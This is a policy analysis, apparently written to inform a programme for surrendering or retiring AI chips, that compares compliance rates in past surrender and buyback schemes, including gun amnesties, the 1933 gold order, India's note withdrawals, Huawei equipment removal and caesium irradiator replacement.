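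On June 14, 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down six to three in *Garland v. Cargill*. The law defines a machine gun as a gun that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". The majority held that a rifle with a bump stock does not do this, because the trigger must reset before each shot, and that ATF had therefore exceeded its authority. Michael Cargill, who brought the case, had surrendered two bump stocks under protest.

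People who had ignored the rule benefited from the ruling, because they still had their bump stocks and were no longer breaking federal law, though some states had their own bans. Owners who had obeyed had destroyed theirs for nothing. Anyone who followed the case has learned that waiting can be worthwhile when an agency bans something by reinterpreting an old law. Owners of AI chips have far more at stake and better lawyers, so an order to surrender chips would be safer from legal challenge if it rested on new legislation that clearly authorised it.

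### Australia's 2017 amnesty

Australia held a national amnesty from July 1 to September 30, 2017, for unregistered guns, including any that owners had kept after the compulsory buyback of the 1990s. People could hand in a gun for destruction, register it or sell it through a licensed dealer, and the police would not prosecute them for having held it. Outside the amnesty, the maximum penalty was 14 years in prison.

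The states and territories received 57,324 guns, or about 22% of the roughly 260,000 illicit guns that Australia's criminal intelligence agency had estimated were in the country. The agency did not regard its estimate as a count. The share taken out of circulation was lower, because the 57,324 includes guns that were registered and stayed in use.

Still, 57,000 guns is a lot for a programme that paid nothing. It probably reached people who had never much wanted a gun, such as those who found one among a dead relative's belongings and were afraid to report it. About 2,500 of the guns were automatic or semi-automatic, so some guns that the 1990s buyback had missed were still being handed in two decades later. Australia made the amnesty permanent in 2021. A permanent amnesty has no deadline to prompt owners to act, but those whose circumstances change later can still hand in their guns.

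A chip smuggler with a paying customer would have little reason to use an amnesty like this one.

### City buybacks and adverse selection

American cities have run voluntary gun buybacks since the 1970s. The police or a charity typically offers a fixed sum, often as a gift card, for any gun brought to a church or car park on a set day, and nobody asks where the gun came from.

Most research on city buybacks asks whether they reduced violence, and generally finds that they did not. Callahan, Rivara and Koepsell (1994) compared gun crimes, deaths and injuries before and after a 1992 Seattle buyback that collected 1,172 guns, and found no significant change. Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2021) used crime reports from many American cities between 1991 and 2015 to compare places with and without buybacks. They also found no reduction in gun crime, and could rule out a fall of more than 1.3%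 in the following year. These results are what one would expect if the buybacks collected only a tiny share of the guns in circulation, or guns unlikely to be used in crime. The results don't measure that share directly.

Kuhn and colleagues (2002) compared 941 handguns from buybacks in Milwaukee with 369 handguns used in homicides and 125 used in suicides in the same county. The buyback guns were more often older, small-calibre revolvers, while the homicide guns were more often semi-automatic pistols. The National Research Council similarly concluded in its 2005 review of firearms research that sellers mostly bring guns that are worth less than the payment or that they have little use for, such as inherited ones.

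This is adverse selection, in which an offer made to everyone on the same terms attracts mainly those who gain from it at the buyer's expense. An owner sells when the gun is worth less to him than the payment. If a city pays $200 per gun, the owner of a rusty revolver worth $40 sells it and gains $160, while the owner of a $600 pistol keeps it.

Suppose the values owners place on their guns are spread evenly between zero and a maximum V. A buyback that pays p per gun then collects a share p/V of the guns, but only (p/V)² of their total value. With V at $1,000 and a payment of $200, it gets 20% of the guns and 4% of the value. If the city doubles the payment, it gets 40% of the guns and 16% of the value, but pays twice as much for the low-value guns it would have received anyway.

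A flat price per AI chip would likewise bring in mostly old models. Setting prices by model, as New Zealand did for guns, would remove much of this problem, but chips of the same model can still differ in value to their owners. An owner may accept much less for an idle H100 than for an identical one serving a customer under contract, so a voluntary programme would get the idle one first.

Cities can design buybacks to collect guns more like those used in crime. For its 2006 buyback, Boston offered $200 gift cards for handguns but nothing for rifles and shotguns, and required sellers to prove that they lived in the city. Braga and Wintemute (2013) found that the guns it collected resembled crime guns more closely than those from Boston's buybacks in the 1990s. But a gun that resembles a crime gun may still have come from someone who would never have used it in a crime.

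### Whether repeated buybacks encourage new purchases

The economist Wallace Mullin argued in 2001 that buybacks could increase the number of guns if people came to expect them. Suppose a gun costs $300 and its owner can resell it for $100, so owning it costs him $200. If he expects the city to pay $200 for it, owning it costs him only $100, and some people who would not otherwise have bought a gun now will. The risk comes from regular buybacks that pay more than the market price. A single buyback that nobody foresaw can't have this effect, although sellers might spend the money on a replacement.

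The argument is sound in theory, but there is little evidence that ordinary buyers behave this way. City buybacks are usually small and irregular, and few people would choose a gun for its resale value at an event that might never happen. There is better evidence that a few people will exploit a generous price. At a Houston buyback in 2022, a man handed in dozens of 3D-printed guns that had cost him a few dollars each and collected $50 apiece. In Utica, New York, the same year, another man exchanged printed gun parts for gift cards worth $21,000. These items were made only because of the buybacks, and organisers in both places then changed their rules.

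People can't print AI chips at home as they can guns, but traders could buy old chips cheaply in one country and sell them to a programme that pays more in another. Mullin's mechanism might also be stronger for chips than for guns, though this is only an inference. Before ordering equipment, data-centre companies calculate what it will be worth in four or five years, so an expected government payment would directly affect their decision to buy. A programme could limit the effect by paying only for chips already in the country before the announcement, but it would need records showing which ones those were.

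## Surrender of gold in 1933 and withdrawal of banknotes

Governments have also called in money. Americans who ignored the 1933 order to surrender their gold saw its price rise by more than two-thirds within ten months, and about half the gold coin outside official hands was never turned in. When India cancelled most of its banknotes in 2016, people returned more than 99% of the cancelled notes by value.

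### Executive Order 6102

Until March 1933, anyone holding dollars could exchange them for gold at $20.67 an ounce. Many people did so that winter because they feared their banks would fail. Franklin Roosevelt, who became president on March 4, closed the banks two days later and stopped them from paying out gold. On April 5 he ordered the public to hand in their gold.

Roosevelt (1933), in *Executive Order 6102*, gave everyone in the continental United States until May 1 to deliver gold coin, gold bullion and gold certificates to the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, or to any of its member banks. A gold certificate was a banknote that the Treasury had promised to redeem in gold. Owners could keep:

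- up to $100 per person in coin and certificates combined, which is five $20 coins
- rare coins with a recognised value to collectors
- reasonable amounts for industry, the professions and the arts
- gold held for foreign governments and central banks, or under a licence

In return, owners received the same amount in ordinary money. The government paid reasonable transport costs, and the Treasury could give more time to owners in hardship. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed risked a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both.

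The government's price was fair when Roosevelt signed the order. Friedman and Schwartz (1980) note in *New Deal Changes in the Banking Structure and Monetary Standard* that gold had stayed close to $20.67 for over a month after the banks stopped paying it out. But around April 20, ten days before the deadline, Roosevelt made clear that he meant to let the dollar fall so that American prices, especially farm prices, would rise. The market price of gold reached $30 within three months.

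In December the Treasury tightened the order, dropping the $100 allowance, and it later set a final deadline of January 17, 1934. By then gold was trading at about $33 and the Treasury still paid $20.67, so an owner who obeyed at the last moment got 63% of the market value. Two weeks later Roosevelt fixed the official price at $35. The gain from holding out was therefore

(35 − 20.67) / 20.67 ≈ 69%

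Coins with a face value of $1,000 contained about 48.4 ounces of gold, worth $1,693 at the new price. Most people couldn't readily collect this 69% gain, because the government had banned unlicensed exports and the Treasury still paid only $20.67 an ounce for coins turned in late. An owner had to get the gold abroad, find an illegal buyer or wait. Waiting eventually worked, because in 1954 the Treasury declared all gold coins minted before April 5, 1933 collector's items and removed all limits on owning them.

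The government took the profit that owners gave up by complying, and some contemporaries were furious. Federal Reserve History's *Roosevelt's Gold Program* quotes critics who called the gold policies "completely immoral", though economic historians now tend to credit the policies with speeding up the recovery from the Depression.

### How much gold coin came back

Friedman and Schwartz reproduce Federal Reserve statistics on how much gold coin remained outside the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Banks. The last column subtracts $287 million, as the Federal Reserve later did for every year back to 1914.

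| End of month | Coin outstanding, as first published | Coin outstanding, after the Federal Reserve's deduction |
|---|---|---|
| February 1933 | $571 million | $284 million |
| March 1933 | $367 million | $80 million |
| April 1933 | $335 million | $48 million |
| December 1933 | $311 million | $24 million |
| January 1934 | $287 million | $0 |

The public and the banks returned $284 million of $571 million in gold coin, or 50%, according to the figures first published. The Federal Reserve then excluded the coin it never received from the total, so the revised figures show a return of 100%. This is another case of deemed compliance, produced here by reducing the denominator.

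Most of the coin that was returned came back before the order. The outstanding amount fell by $204 million in March, 72% of the total decline. Crooked Timber's *definitely finally actually not mistakably off the gold standard* (2015), which uses the revised figures, calls the March decline a "voluntary expression of preference", which is only partly right because Congress had given the president emergency powers over gold on March 9 and owners could see compulsion coming. But many people had withdrawn gold only because they distrusted the banks, and they had less reason to keep it once the government licensed sound banks to reopen in mid-March.

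In April, with the order in force and the deadline approaching, owners returned just $32 million in gold coin, or 9% of the coin then outstanding. They returned another $48 million by the end of January 1934. In total, the order and its successors brought in 22% of the coin outstanding at the end of March 1933.

Some of the $287 million in coin still outstanding was legal at first, because people could keep up to $100 each until the end of December. About 2.9 million people keeping $100 each, or roughly one American in 44, would account for the whole sum, so much of the coin outstanding in 1933 may have been in small lawful holdings. But after the Treasury withdrew the allowance, owners returned only $24 million in January, so few small holders can have complied.

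The totals also include coin in commercial bank vaults, which the statistics do not separate from coin in private hands. Banks had little choice about complying, since they needed a government licence to reopen. If they held any coin and handed in all of it, the public returned less than 50% of its own. As an illustration, if banks had held $100 million at the end of February, the public would have returned $184 million of $471 million, or 39%.

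### The missing $287 million

The Federal Reserve assumed that owners had mostly lost, destroyed or exported the missing coin, or put it into collections, though it accepted that private holders still kept some illegally. Friedman and Schwartz checked whether those explanations could account for such a large sum.

For losses, they used the record of national bank notes, a paper currency that disappeared at a rate of roughly $1 per $1,000 a year. People presumably lose gold less often than paper. The Director of the Mint had already corrected the figures for losses up to 1907, and the amount of coin in circulation averaged $490 million from then until 1933, so losses came to at most

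$490 million × 0.001 × 26 years ≈ $12.7 million

Gold left the country unrecorded mainly when immigrants sent money home and when Americans travelled abroad. Friedman and Schwartz estimated these exports at $80 million by applying a ratio from 1873–1900 to later payments, and thought this might be too high. They also found that owners surrendered less than $12 million between June 1934 and June 1960. Together the three amounts come to about $105 million, or 37% of the $287 million in missing coin. Friedman and Schwartz concluded that private owners had illegally kept "the bulk" of the missing coin.

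The calculation for losses is convincing. The calculation for exports is weaker because it assumes that travellers and immigrants behaved in the 1920s much as they had in the 1880s. Friedman and Schwartz also do not estimate lawful coin collections. Still, the illegal share in January 1934 would fall below half only if collections and additional exports accounted for about another $50 million.

If the estimates of losses and exports are right, about $478 million in coin still existed in the country, and coverage was 59% rather than 50%, or 29% rather than 22% for the period after the order.

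Henderson (2010) suggests that the Federal Reserve revised its old figures because governments dislike admitting to civil disobedience on this scale. He gave a hypothetical example in which the government expected an amount x and found only 0.8x. One reader took this to mean that 20% of owners had defied the order, and Henderson explained that he had made the number up.

### How often the government enforced the order

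The government had the names of some hoarders because the banks had recently paid gold out to them. According to the National Archives, the Federal Reserve Banks supplied lists of about 5,000 possible hoarders, which the head of the agency that became the FBI sent to 21 field offices. Agents then visited the people named. Most surrendered their gold, but nearly 300 were still refusing when the Justice Department prepared to take legal action.

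Time's *Gold Indictment No. 1* reported that known hoarders had given up $38.9 million since April 5 and unknown ones more than $300 million, while $560 million was still outstanding. Most of the $300 million must have been certificates, because coin outstanding fell by only $56 million between the end of March and the end of December. The visits evidently worked on the people who received them, but those people returned only about a ninth of the total.

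In August Roosevelt issued a new order to find out what gold people still held. It required owners to file returns describing their gold, and Roosevelt treated each return as an application for a licence to keep it. An owner who had ignored the April order would have admitted this by filing a return.

Prosecutions seem to have been very rare. Frederick Campbell of New York, the man in Time's headline, was indicted although he had not hidden his gold. He had bought 27 gold bars and left them with his bank for safekeeping, according to the federal district court in Manhattan in *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank of City of New York* (1933). Time valued his deposit at $135,000, or about $229,000 at the later price. The court dismissed one count of the indictment. Time also reported that police in Virginia asked whether to charge 15 people found with $2,000 in gold, and the Justice Department said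 no.

The maximum fine, $10,000, was also small for large holders. At a gain of 69%, anyone with more than about $14,400 in gold stood to make more by keeping it than he could be fined. Prison was the only penalty that could deter such holders, and hardly anyone faced it.

### India cancels its largest notes

On November 8, 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India's ₹500 and ₹1,000 notes would no longer be legal tender. He wanted to curb "black money" (wealth hidden from the tax authorities), remove counterfeits and reduce the use of cash, according to Business Standard's *Ten years after demonetisation, puzzles persist between cash and clicks* (2026). The two notes made up more than 86% of the value of currency in circulation.

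People could pay the old notes into a bank account until December 30, a little over seven weeks later. A 2017 Act then ended the central bank's obligation to honour them. The Reserve Bank of India's *VIII. Currency Management*, a chapter of its 2017–18 annual report, describes a short grace period for Indian citizens who had been abroad. The bank received about 77,000 claims under this scheme and found 68% of them eligible. The other claimants presumably lost their money, or at least could not recover it this way.

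The Reserve Bank counted, verified and shredded the returned notes, working double shifts on extra machines, some of them leased. The notes totalled ₹15.31 trillion. The News Minute's *Over 99 per cent of demonetised notes back with RBI* reports that the bank put the amount in circulation on the day of the announcement at ₹15.42 trillion, so people had returned 99.3%.

Factly calculated 99.16% instead, using the number of notes that the government had reported to parliament:

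17.165 billion × ₹500 + 6.858 billion × ₹1,000 = ₹15.44 trillion

The two denominators differ by about 0.15%, whereas New Zealand's estimates of its banned guns differed by a factor of more than four. An issuer knows almost exactly how many notes are outstanding because it printed them all and destroys them itself. Its figure also includes notes that people had lost or burned, so the share of surviving notes that were returned was higher than 99.3%.

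### Why a high return did not mean the government had caught anyone

Nearly all the notes came back because any that weren't returned became worthless. An honest owner could keep their full value by taking them to a bank. An owner of undeclared cash risked tax and penalties, but even an expensive way of getting the notes into a bank was better than losing all of their value.

Such owners might have lost their notes because they were too frightened to deposit them, or they might have deposited them and attracted a tax inspector. The return rate nearly rules out large losses from undeposited notes. Only ₹107 billion, or 0.7% of the total, was never returned, and some of that must have been notes that honest people had lost or forgotten. Scroll.in's *Over 99% of banned notes in circulation before demonetisation have been returned* was among the reports that treated the return rate as evidence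 that the policy had failed.

The figure doesn't cover tax inspections. Firstpost's *Reserve Bank of India says 99.3% of demonetised Rs 500* notes that the tax authorities could scrutinise unusual deposits, and a deposit at least links previously anonymous cash to a name. But a deposit doesn't prove that its owner evaded tax. Someone with undeclared notes could divide them among the accounts of relatives and employees, or pay a commission to a trader who could plausibly declare them as a day's takings. And people who kept their hidden wealth in land, jewellery or foreign accounts had nothing to hand in.

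One cannot tell how many evaders the government caught without knowing how much extra tax it eventually collected on those deposits. Ranade points out in *Demonetisation At Ten And The Reckoning That Is Still Owed* that ten years later India still has no comprehensive assessment of the policy's costs and gains.

Retiring the old notes also did not reduce the use of cash for long. Currency in circulation was about ₹18 trillion before the announcement and now exceeds ₹43 trillion, though growth in prices and the economy explains a good part of the increase. The redesigned ₹500 note makes up about 86% of the value, almost exactly the share that the two cancelled notes had. A programme can recover nearly all of a stock and still change little if replacements are available almost immediately.

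### The 2,000-rupee note

India had introduced a ₹2,000 note in 2016 to replace the lost cash quickly. On May 19, 2023, the Reserve Bank announced that it was withdrawing this note too, but on much gentler terms. The note is still legal tender. Bank branches accepted the notes until October 7, 2023, and since then people have been able to take them to any of 19 Reserve Bank offices, or post them there for credit to a bank account.

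By April 30, 2026 people had returned 98.47% of the ₹3.56 trillion that had been in circulation, leaving ₹54.5 billion, according to Reserve Bank of India's *Withdrawal of ₹2000 Denomination Banknotes* (2026). This still appears to be the latest count, since Business Today's *₹5,451 crore in ₹2,000 notes is still with the public* (2026) was using it in late November. (A crore is 10 million.)

The return rate is less than one percentage point below the 2016 rate, even though holders of these notes never faced losing their value. So a very high return rate does not require cancellation. It was enough that keeping the notes brought no advantage, exchanging them was free, and using them was becoming inconvenient as they disappeared from shops and banks.

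The last notes are coming in slowly. Two months earlier, at the end of February, the Reserve Bank of India had counted ₹55.5 billion outstanding. About ₹0.5 billion a month has come in since then, and at that pace the rest would take nine years to return.

### Deutsche Marks without a deadline

Germany has never set a deadline for its old currency. Euro notes and coins replaced the Deutsche Mark on January 1, 2002, and German shops went on accepting marks for about two months. Since then the only official use for a mark has been to exchange it. Bundesbank's *Frequently asked questions about DM banknotes* confirms that people can do so indefinitely, free of charge and in unlimited amounts, at 1.95583 marks to the euro. (The Bundesbank is Germany's central bank.)

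Giedroyc, in *German coins, notes still honored*, puts the notes in circulation at the end of 2001 at €76.57 billion, or about DM 150 billion. The Bundesbank publishes what is left each month:

| Date | Deutsche Mark notes outstanding | Share of the end-2001 stock |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2002 | DM 41.0 billion | 27% |
| March 31, 2002 | DM 14.1 billion | 9% |
| December 31, 2002 | DM 9.4 billion | 6% |
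| December 30, 2010 | DM 6.5 billion | 4% |
| August 31, 2026 | DM 5.6 billion | 4% |

People therefore returned about 94% of the notes within a year and just over 96% by August 2026. The rate is higher if the count starts earlier. Central Banking's *Bundesbank* reported in early 2002 that the DM 26.9 billion then outstanding was 10% of the notes, which implies an original stock of about DM 269 billion, apparently at the end of 2000. On that basis, nearly 98% have been returned. The stock shrank so much during 2001 presumably because people spent or deposited cash they had hoarded before the changeover.

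Far fewer of the coins came back. In the same report, 54% of the coins, worth about DM 8.7 billion, had not been returned. If that percentage refers to value, there were originally about DM 16 billion in coins, and the DM 6.5 billion still missing today is 40% of that. A jar of pfennigs is heavy, worth little and easy to forget, so many owners won't make the trip to exchange one, even for its full value.

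Returns have almost stopped. The value of outstanding notes fell by about DM 40 million, or 0.7%, over the year to August 2026, and at that rate it would take about 140 years for all of them to be returned. Many of the notes will never come back. Burkhard Balz, a Bundesbank official, told Fakti.bg that some of the missing money "has certainly been lost or destroyed". The same article describes a 66-year-old woman who found marks in drawers and envelopes and hesitated to exchange them because of the memories attached to them.

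India's stricter deadline in 2016 may have raised the share of banknotes returned by one to three percentage points compared with Germany, but some honest people lost their savings. People who kept Deutsche Marks have lost only interest, because they can still exchange them.

### Value that depends on the issuer

An issuer can cancel a banknote's value, but gold keeps its value outside the programme. Suppose an owner thinks only about money. He gives an item up when

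P − c > K − e

where P is the payment, c is what surrendering costs him (including any tax or awkward questions), K is what the item is worth if he keeps it, and e is the penalty for keeping it multiplied by the chance of being caught. For India's cancelled notes K was zero, so surrender paid as long as c was smaller than P. For ₹2,000 notes and Deutsche Marks, K is no greater than P, and free exchange keeps c low.

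For gold, K was as much as 1.69 times P, so e had to make up the difference. An owner with $1,000 in coin stood to gain $693 by keeping it. Leaving prison aside, this was worthwhile unless he thought his chance of being caught and fined the maximum of $10,000 was above about 7%. An owner on a Federal Reserve Bank's list might well have thought it was that high, but one who had kept coins at home since before the panic had no reason to.

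| Item | Value outstanding at the start | Still outstanding | Returned | What an unreturned item was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gold coin, to January 1934 | $571 million | $287 million | 50% | Its gold, which had risen 69% |
| US gold certificates, to January 1934 | $649 million | $178 million | 73% | Its face value at most |
| India's ₹500 and ₹1,000 notes | ₹15.42 trillion | ₹0.11 trillion | 99.3% | Nothing |
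| India's ₹2,000 notes, to April 2026 | ₹3.56 trillion | ₹0.05 trillion | 98.5% | Its face value |
| Deutsche Mark notes, to August 2026 | DM 150 billion | DM 5.6 billion | 96% | Its face value |

The table alone is weak evidence because these countries and decades differ in so many ways. The two rows for American gold make a better comparison because the same order covered coin and certificates, with the same deadlines and penalties. By January 1934 holders had returned 73% of the certificates and 50% of the coin. The gap then widened much further. Friedman and Schwartz report that only $30 million in certificates was still outstanding at the end of 1960, which means holders had returned 83% of the certificates outstanding in 1934. Over roughly the same period they returned about 4% of the coin still missing in 1934.

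Banks held a larger share of the certificates than of the coins, and banks complied, which explains part of the early gap. It can hardly explain what happened after 1934, when the banks had presumably handed in everything they had. A certificate was only a promise from the Treasury, which had stopped honoring it, and by 1960 an old one bought no more than any other banknote of the same denomination. The Treasury could not cancel the value of the metal in a coin, just as a government cannot stop an AI chip from computing by declaring it void. A buyer in London would pay the world price for the metal regardless of US law.

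## Equipment that organisations were told or paid to replace

The car owners, gun owners and gold hoarders in the earlier cases were mostly private individuals. Most AI chips belong to organisations, which have known addresses and usually a regulator, so they might comply more fully. Some evidence comes from telecoms carriers that had to remove Chinese equipment, and from hospitals and universities that the US government paid to give up radioactive machines. By the end of 2025, hospitals and blood banks had given up 89% of the machines Congress wanted removed. Five weeks after their deadline, the American carriers had certified only 42% of their projects as complete.

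### Huawei and ZTE equipment in American networks

Network equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE is probably a closer parallel to AI chips than anything discussed so far. The equipment works and earns money for the firm using it, but the government objects to it on national security grounds.

In March 2020 the president signed a law requiring the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to reimburse carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of such equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, only carriers with 2 million or fewer customers were eligible at first, and Congress later extended the offer to some larger ones. Carriers had to apply, but many had little real choice because the FCC had already barred them from using federal universal service subsidies to buy or maintain the equipment. A rural carrier that depended on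 those subsidies would have struggled to keep it running.

The applications also set the total against which removals could be measured. A carrier that joined had to remove all the covered equipment that was in its network on the day it applied, and to account in detail for what it removed and what it bought instead. The resulting list is precise, but it excludes equipment owned by anyone who did not apply.

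Congress appropriated $1.9 billion in December 2020, before carriers' costs were approved. Those costs later came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The FCC therefore began by allocating only about 39.5% of approved costs (FCC, 2026). A carrier with $10 million in approved costs could at first claim about $3.95 million and had to find the rest or wait.

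In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury, a loan it repaid in September 2026 with help from an auction of radio spectrum. The first payments from the loan went out on May 8, 2025, and the smaller carriers then had one year to finish. One larger carrier, Level 3, received only what was left over, 29.79% of its approved costs, and has until May 2027 to finish. Its progress should give some idea of how much the money matters.

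### How much the carriers have removed

The FCC's latest count, from June 15, 2026, covers the 126 applications from carriers with up to 2 million customers. Its report includes several figures that could be used to measure progress.

| Measure | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier has certified that all covered equipment is gone | 53 of 126 applications | 42% |
| Carrier has begun the closing-out process | 22 of 126 applications | 17% |
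| Carrier has completed the closing-out process | 12 of 126 applications | 10% |
| FCC has approved the reimbursement claims (all carriers) | $1.49 billion of $4.98 billion | 30% |

Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares the 53 with 13 in the December 2025 report, which would mean that completions quadrupled in six months. But the same outlet's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* describes the 13 as participants that had started closing out. If that is right, the comparable figure for June is 22, and the programme sped up much less.

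None of these measures gives the share of equipment removed. An application counts as complete only when the last item has gone, so a carrier that has replaced 95 of its 100 masts still counts as incomplete. The completion rate could also overstate removal, because the first carriers to finish may have had the smallest networks, and the 42% of applications that are complete would then cover less than 42% of the equipment. The low share of money paid out is consistent with this, though the delay between doing work and claiming for it would also lower that share.

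The FCC can extend a carrier's deadline only if the carrier shows that the delay is not its fault. It refused two requests in March, one from a school district (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests*, 2026). It granted 26 extensions in May, the longest for six months, and four more in June (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026).

There were 30 extensions but 73 applications without a final certification, presumably partly because some carriers filed several applications. The FCC also reports that some of the other carriers without a final certification had told it they were finished, so the true completion rate in June was probably above 42%. The May extensions ran out by early November, and the FCC's next report to Congress is due in December 2026.

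### Supply, labour and inspection

Money was the main obstacle until 2025, but carriers have since blamed practical problems. Of the 80 progress updates they filed in spring 2026, about 35% mentioned trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of labour, 15% bad weather and 11% delays with permits or access to sites. Six months earlier, only 17% mentioned problems with supply and 9% problems with labour.

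The increase could have happened without conditions getting worse. Carriers stop filing updates once they certify completion, so the later figures come increasingly from the carriers with the hardest jobs. Carriers hoping for an extension also had a good reason to mention causes beyond their control.

But the deadline itself may have contributed. It made dozens of carriers order similar equipment and hire similar crews in the same twelve months, and they complained to the FCC about increased competition for replacements. Parts shortages similarly slowed the Takata recalls. If a retirement programme offered monitored AI chips in exchange for unmonitored ones, it would have to compete with other buyers for the monitored chips, so it could run short even if every owner was willing to swap.

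The FCC relies first on carriers' own reports to verify compliance. Carriers certify each quarterly update, report their spending twice a year, and file a final certification when they finish. The FCC then checks invoices, audits carriers and inspects premises. In May 2026 it proposed fining Stealth Communications Services $14,000 for refusing inspectors access to two sites. That is tiny compared with the programme's approved costs, which averaged nearly $40 million per application. A carrier that breaks the rules and does not correct the breach faces a more serious penalty, because it must repay everything it has received.

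### Britain's order to remove Huawei

Britain gave its operators more time and relied on fines instead of reimbursement. The government announced in 2020 that Huawei equipment had to be out of 5G mobile networks by the end of 2027. BT and Vodafone, two of the largest operators, had warned that removal would take at least five years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. In October 2022 the government turned the policy into a legal direction to 35 operators, which UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) summarises. It banned new Huawei installations in 5G networks immediately and set several dates for removing old equipment:

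| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| January 28, 2023 | No Huawei equipment at sites significant to national security |
| July 31, 2023 | Huawei supplies at most 35% of the 5G access network (the part that connects customers) |
| October 31, 2023, moved from July | Huawei supplies at most 35% of the full-fibre access network |
| December 31, 2023, moved from January | No Huawei equipment in the core (the central part that routes traffic) |
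| End of 2027 | No Huawei equipment in 5G networks |

The government moved two of the dates because the pandemic and supply problems had delayed a few operators, which might otherwise have had to cut off customers. Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear* reported that BT's chief executive had warned of outages if the removal went too fast.

BT still missed the later date for the core. ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline* quotes an analyst who called it a narrow miss, since other suppliers' equipment already carried almost all the core traffic and BT was about to shut down its old 3G network. BT's mobile network, EE, met the 35% cap on 5G access equipment, and most other operators seemed to be making adequate progress, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024). TechRadar's *BT reportedly misses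 deadline to ditch Huawei kit* describes BT's 4G and 5G networks as free of Huawei equipment by then. That can only be true of the core, because the same article says BT still had to remove Huawei equipment from the access network by 2027.

Nobody outside government can calculate the coverage so far. In March 2026 someone asked Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, for a list of breaches by the four big mobile operators. Ofcom replied that it held no such list (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It collects data on the operators' progress and passes it to the responsible minister, who decides whether they have complied. Ofcom added that exceptions for national security might apply to future requests. A chip programme run on security grounds could easily be just as hard to assess.

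Even full compliance would leave Huawei equipment in Britain, since the direction only caps it in full-fibre networks. The government concentrated on the parts of the network it thought most dangerous and let operators use up some of the other equipment. The long timetable also let operators retire some equipment during ordinary upgrades, as BT did with 3G.

### Paying hospitals to give up caesium

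Caesium irradiators expose blood, cells or small animals to gamma rays from caesium-137. Hospitals and blood banks use them on donated blood to prevent a rare but usually fatal reaction to transfusions, and researchers use similar machines on cells and small animals. The caesium is in a soft powder that spreads easily and sticks to surfaces, so terrorists could use it in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. X-ray machines can do the same work in most cases and contain no radioactive material.

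Since 2015 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, has paid owners to replace cesium irradiators with X-ray machines. NNSA removes the old machine free of charge, a service it values at $500,000, and refunds half the price of the new one, according to the head of the responsible office in *Office of Radiological Security* (Hirsch, 2025). It pays the refund only when the old machine has gone and the new one is working, according to *Radiological Security Through Cesium Irradiator Replacement in the United States*, by Garrison, Itamura and colleagues. Owners therefore can't take the money and keep the old machine, as some of Verizon's customers did with their Note7 phones.

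In 2018 Congress set the end of 2027 as the target for eliminating caesium blood irradiators. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* calls this target a mandate, but it binds only the department. The U.S. Code's *Acceleration of replacement of cesium blood irradiation sources* requires the replacement programme to be voluntary for owners.

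The offer seems to have worked mainly by removing the cost of disposal. Hospitals did not have to dispose of machines they no longer used, and commercial sites in the United States generally did not accept the larger caesium sources. GAO interviewed six licence holders for *High-Risk Radioactive Material*. One official doubted that the facility could have disposed of its irradiators without NNSA's money and expected it would have kept them all. Another thought his institution would probably still have one. GAO warns that such interviews do not represent all owners.

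Surrendering an irradiator cost so much that owners kept machines they would have been glad to lose. A safety officer quoted in UConn Today's *Irradiator Removal Saves Millions of Dollars While Making Campuses Safer* put the cost of disposal at about $580,000 per machine. The removal of its irradiators spared the University of Connecticut that expense, along with FBI background checks on users and round-the-clock monitoring. Few owners of AI chips face this obstacle, because a chip costs little to dispose of.

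### How many irradiators are left

By December 31, 2025, NNSA had eliminated 389 of 436 blood irradiators, or 89%. The percentages in its publicity are usually higher because they include machines still in use. NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026) gives 94%, which includes machines under contract for removal. The 82% that UConn Today reported for September 2024 also included pledges. Counting machines before they are removed resembles deemed compliance, though these machines will probably be removed eventually.

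Forty-seven blood irradiators remained at the start of 2026, and about 26 had no removal contract. NNSA had removed 16 in the second half of 2025. At that pace it could remove all 47 by the middle of 2027, so it appears to have the capacity to meet the target. Meeting it will depend on the owners of those 26, who are free to refuse. NNSA (2026) has since declared North Dakota the 14th state or territory free of high-risk caesium-137, and Vermont became the 15th after a removal in July, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*.

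The total of 436 looks reliable. Garrison and colleagues estimated in 2018 that about 400 blood irradiators were in use, and NNSA had already replaced at least 34 by then. The figures for research machines are less consistent. The 2018 estimate was that 315 were in use. By July 2025 NNSA had eliminated 273, and Hirsch reports that 61% of the inventory was either eliminated or under contract. That would mean an inventory of at least about 440 research machines.

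Replacements made before the 2018 estimate explain only a little of the difference. Perhaps the later inventory includes machines that were idle in 2018, or ones that NNSA had removed before 2015. The figures for all types combined are also inconsistent. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Security* (2023) puts the number in use in 2015 at about 750. NNSA had eliminated 646 by July 2025, which would be 86% of 750, but Hirsch gives only 75% even with contracts included. Officials counting AI chips would also have to decide early whether to include unused chips in storage.

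### Delays and proof of removal

Blood centres often need the replacement X-ray machine running before they can give up the old irradiator, because they cannot stop supplying irradiated blood. Some laboratories run both machines side by side for weeks or months to check that the results agree. For years there were also too few containers approved for moving the radioactive sources by road, so NNSA had to develop two new types. According to NNSA, each removal takes months to years of planning.

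The pace of replacement also depends on funding. In 2018 NNSA planned to replace 70 machines a year, if money and volunteers allowed. It replaced 93 in fiscal year 2022. According to GAO, it projected spending almost $59 million that year on removing and replacing irradiators. That is roughly $630,000 per machine. The Department of Energy has requested 25% less for radiological security in 2027 than Congress provided for 2026. It expects the smaller sum to be enough because the 2026 budget exceeded its request and will pay for some of the 2027 work.

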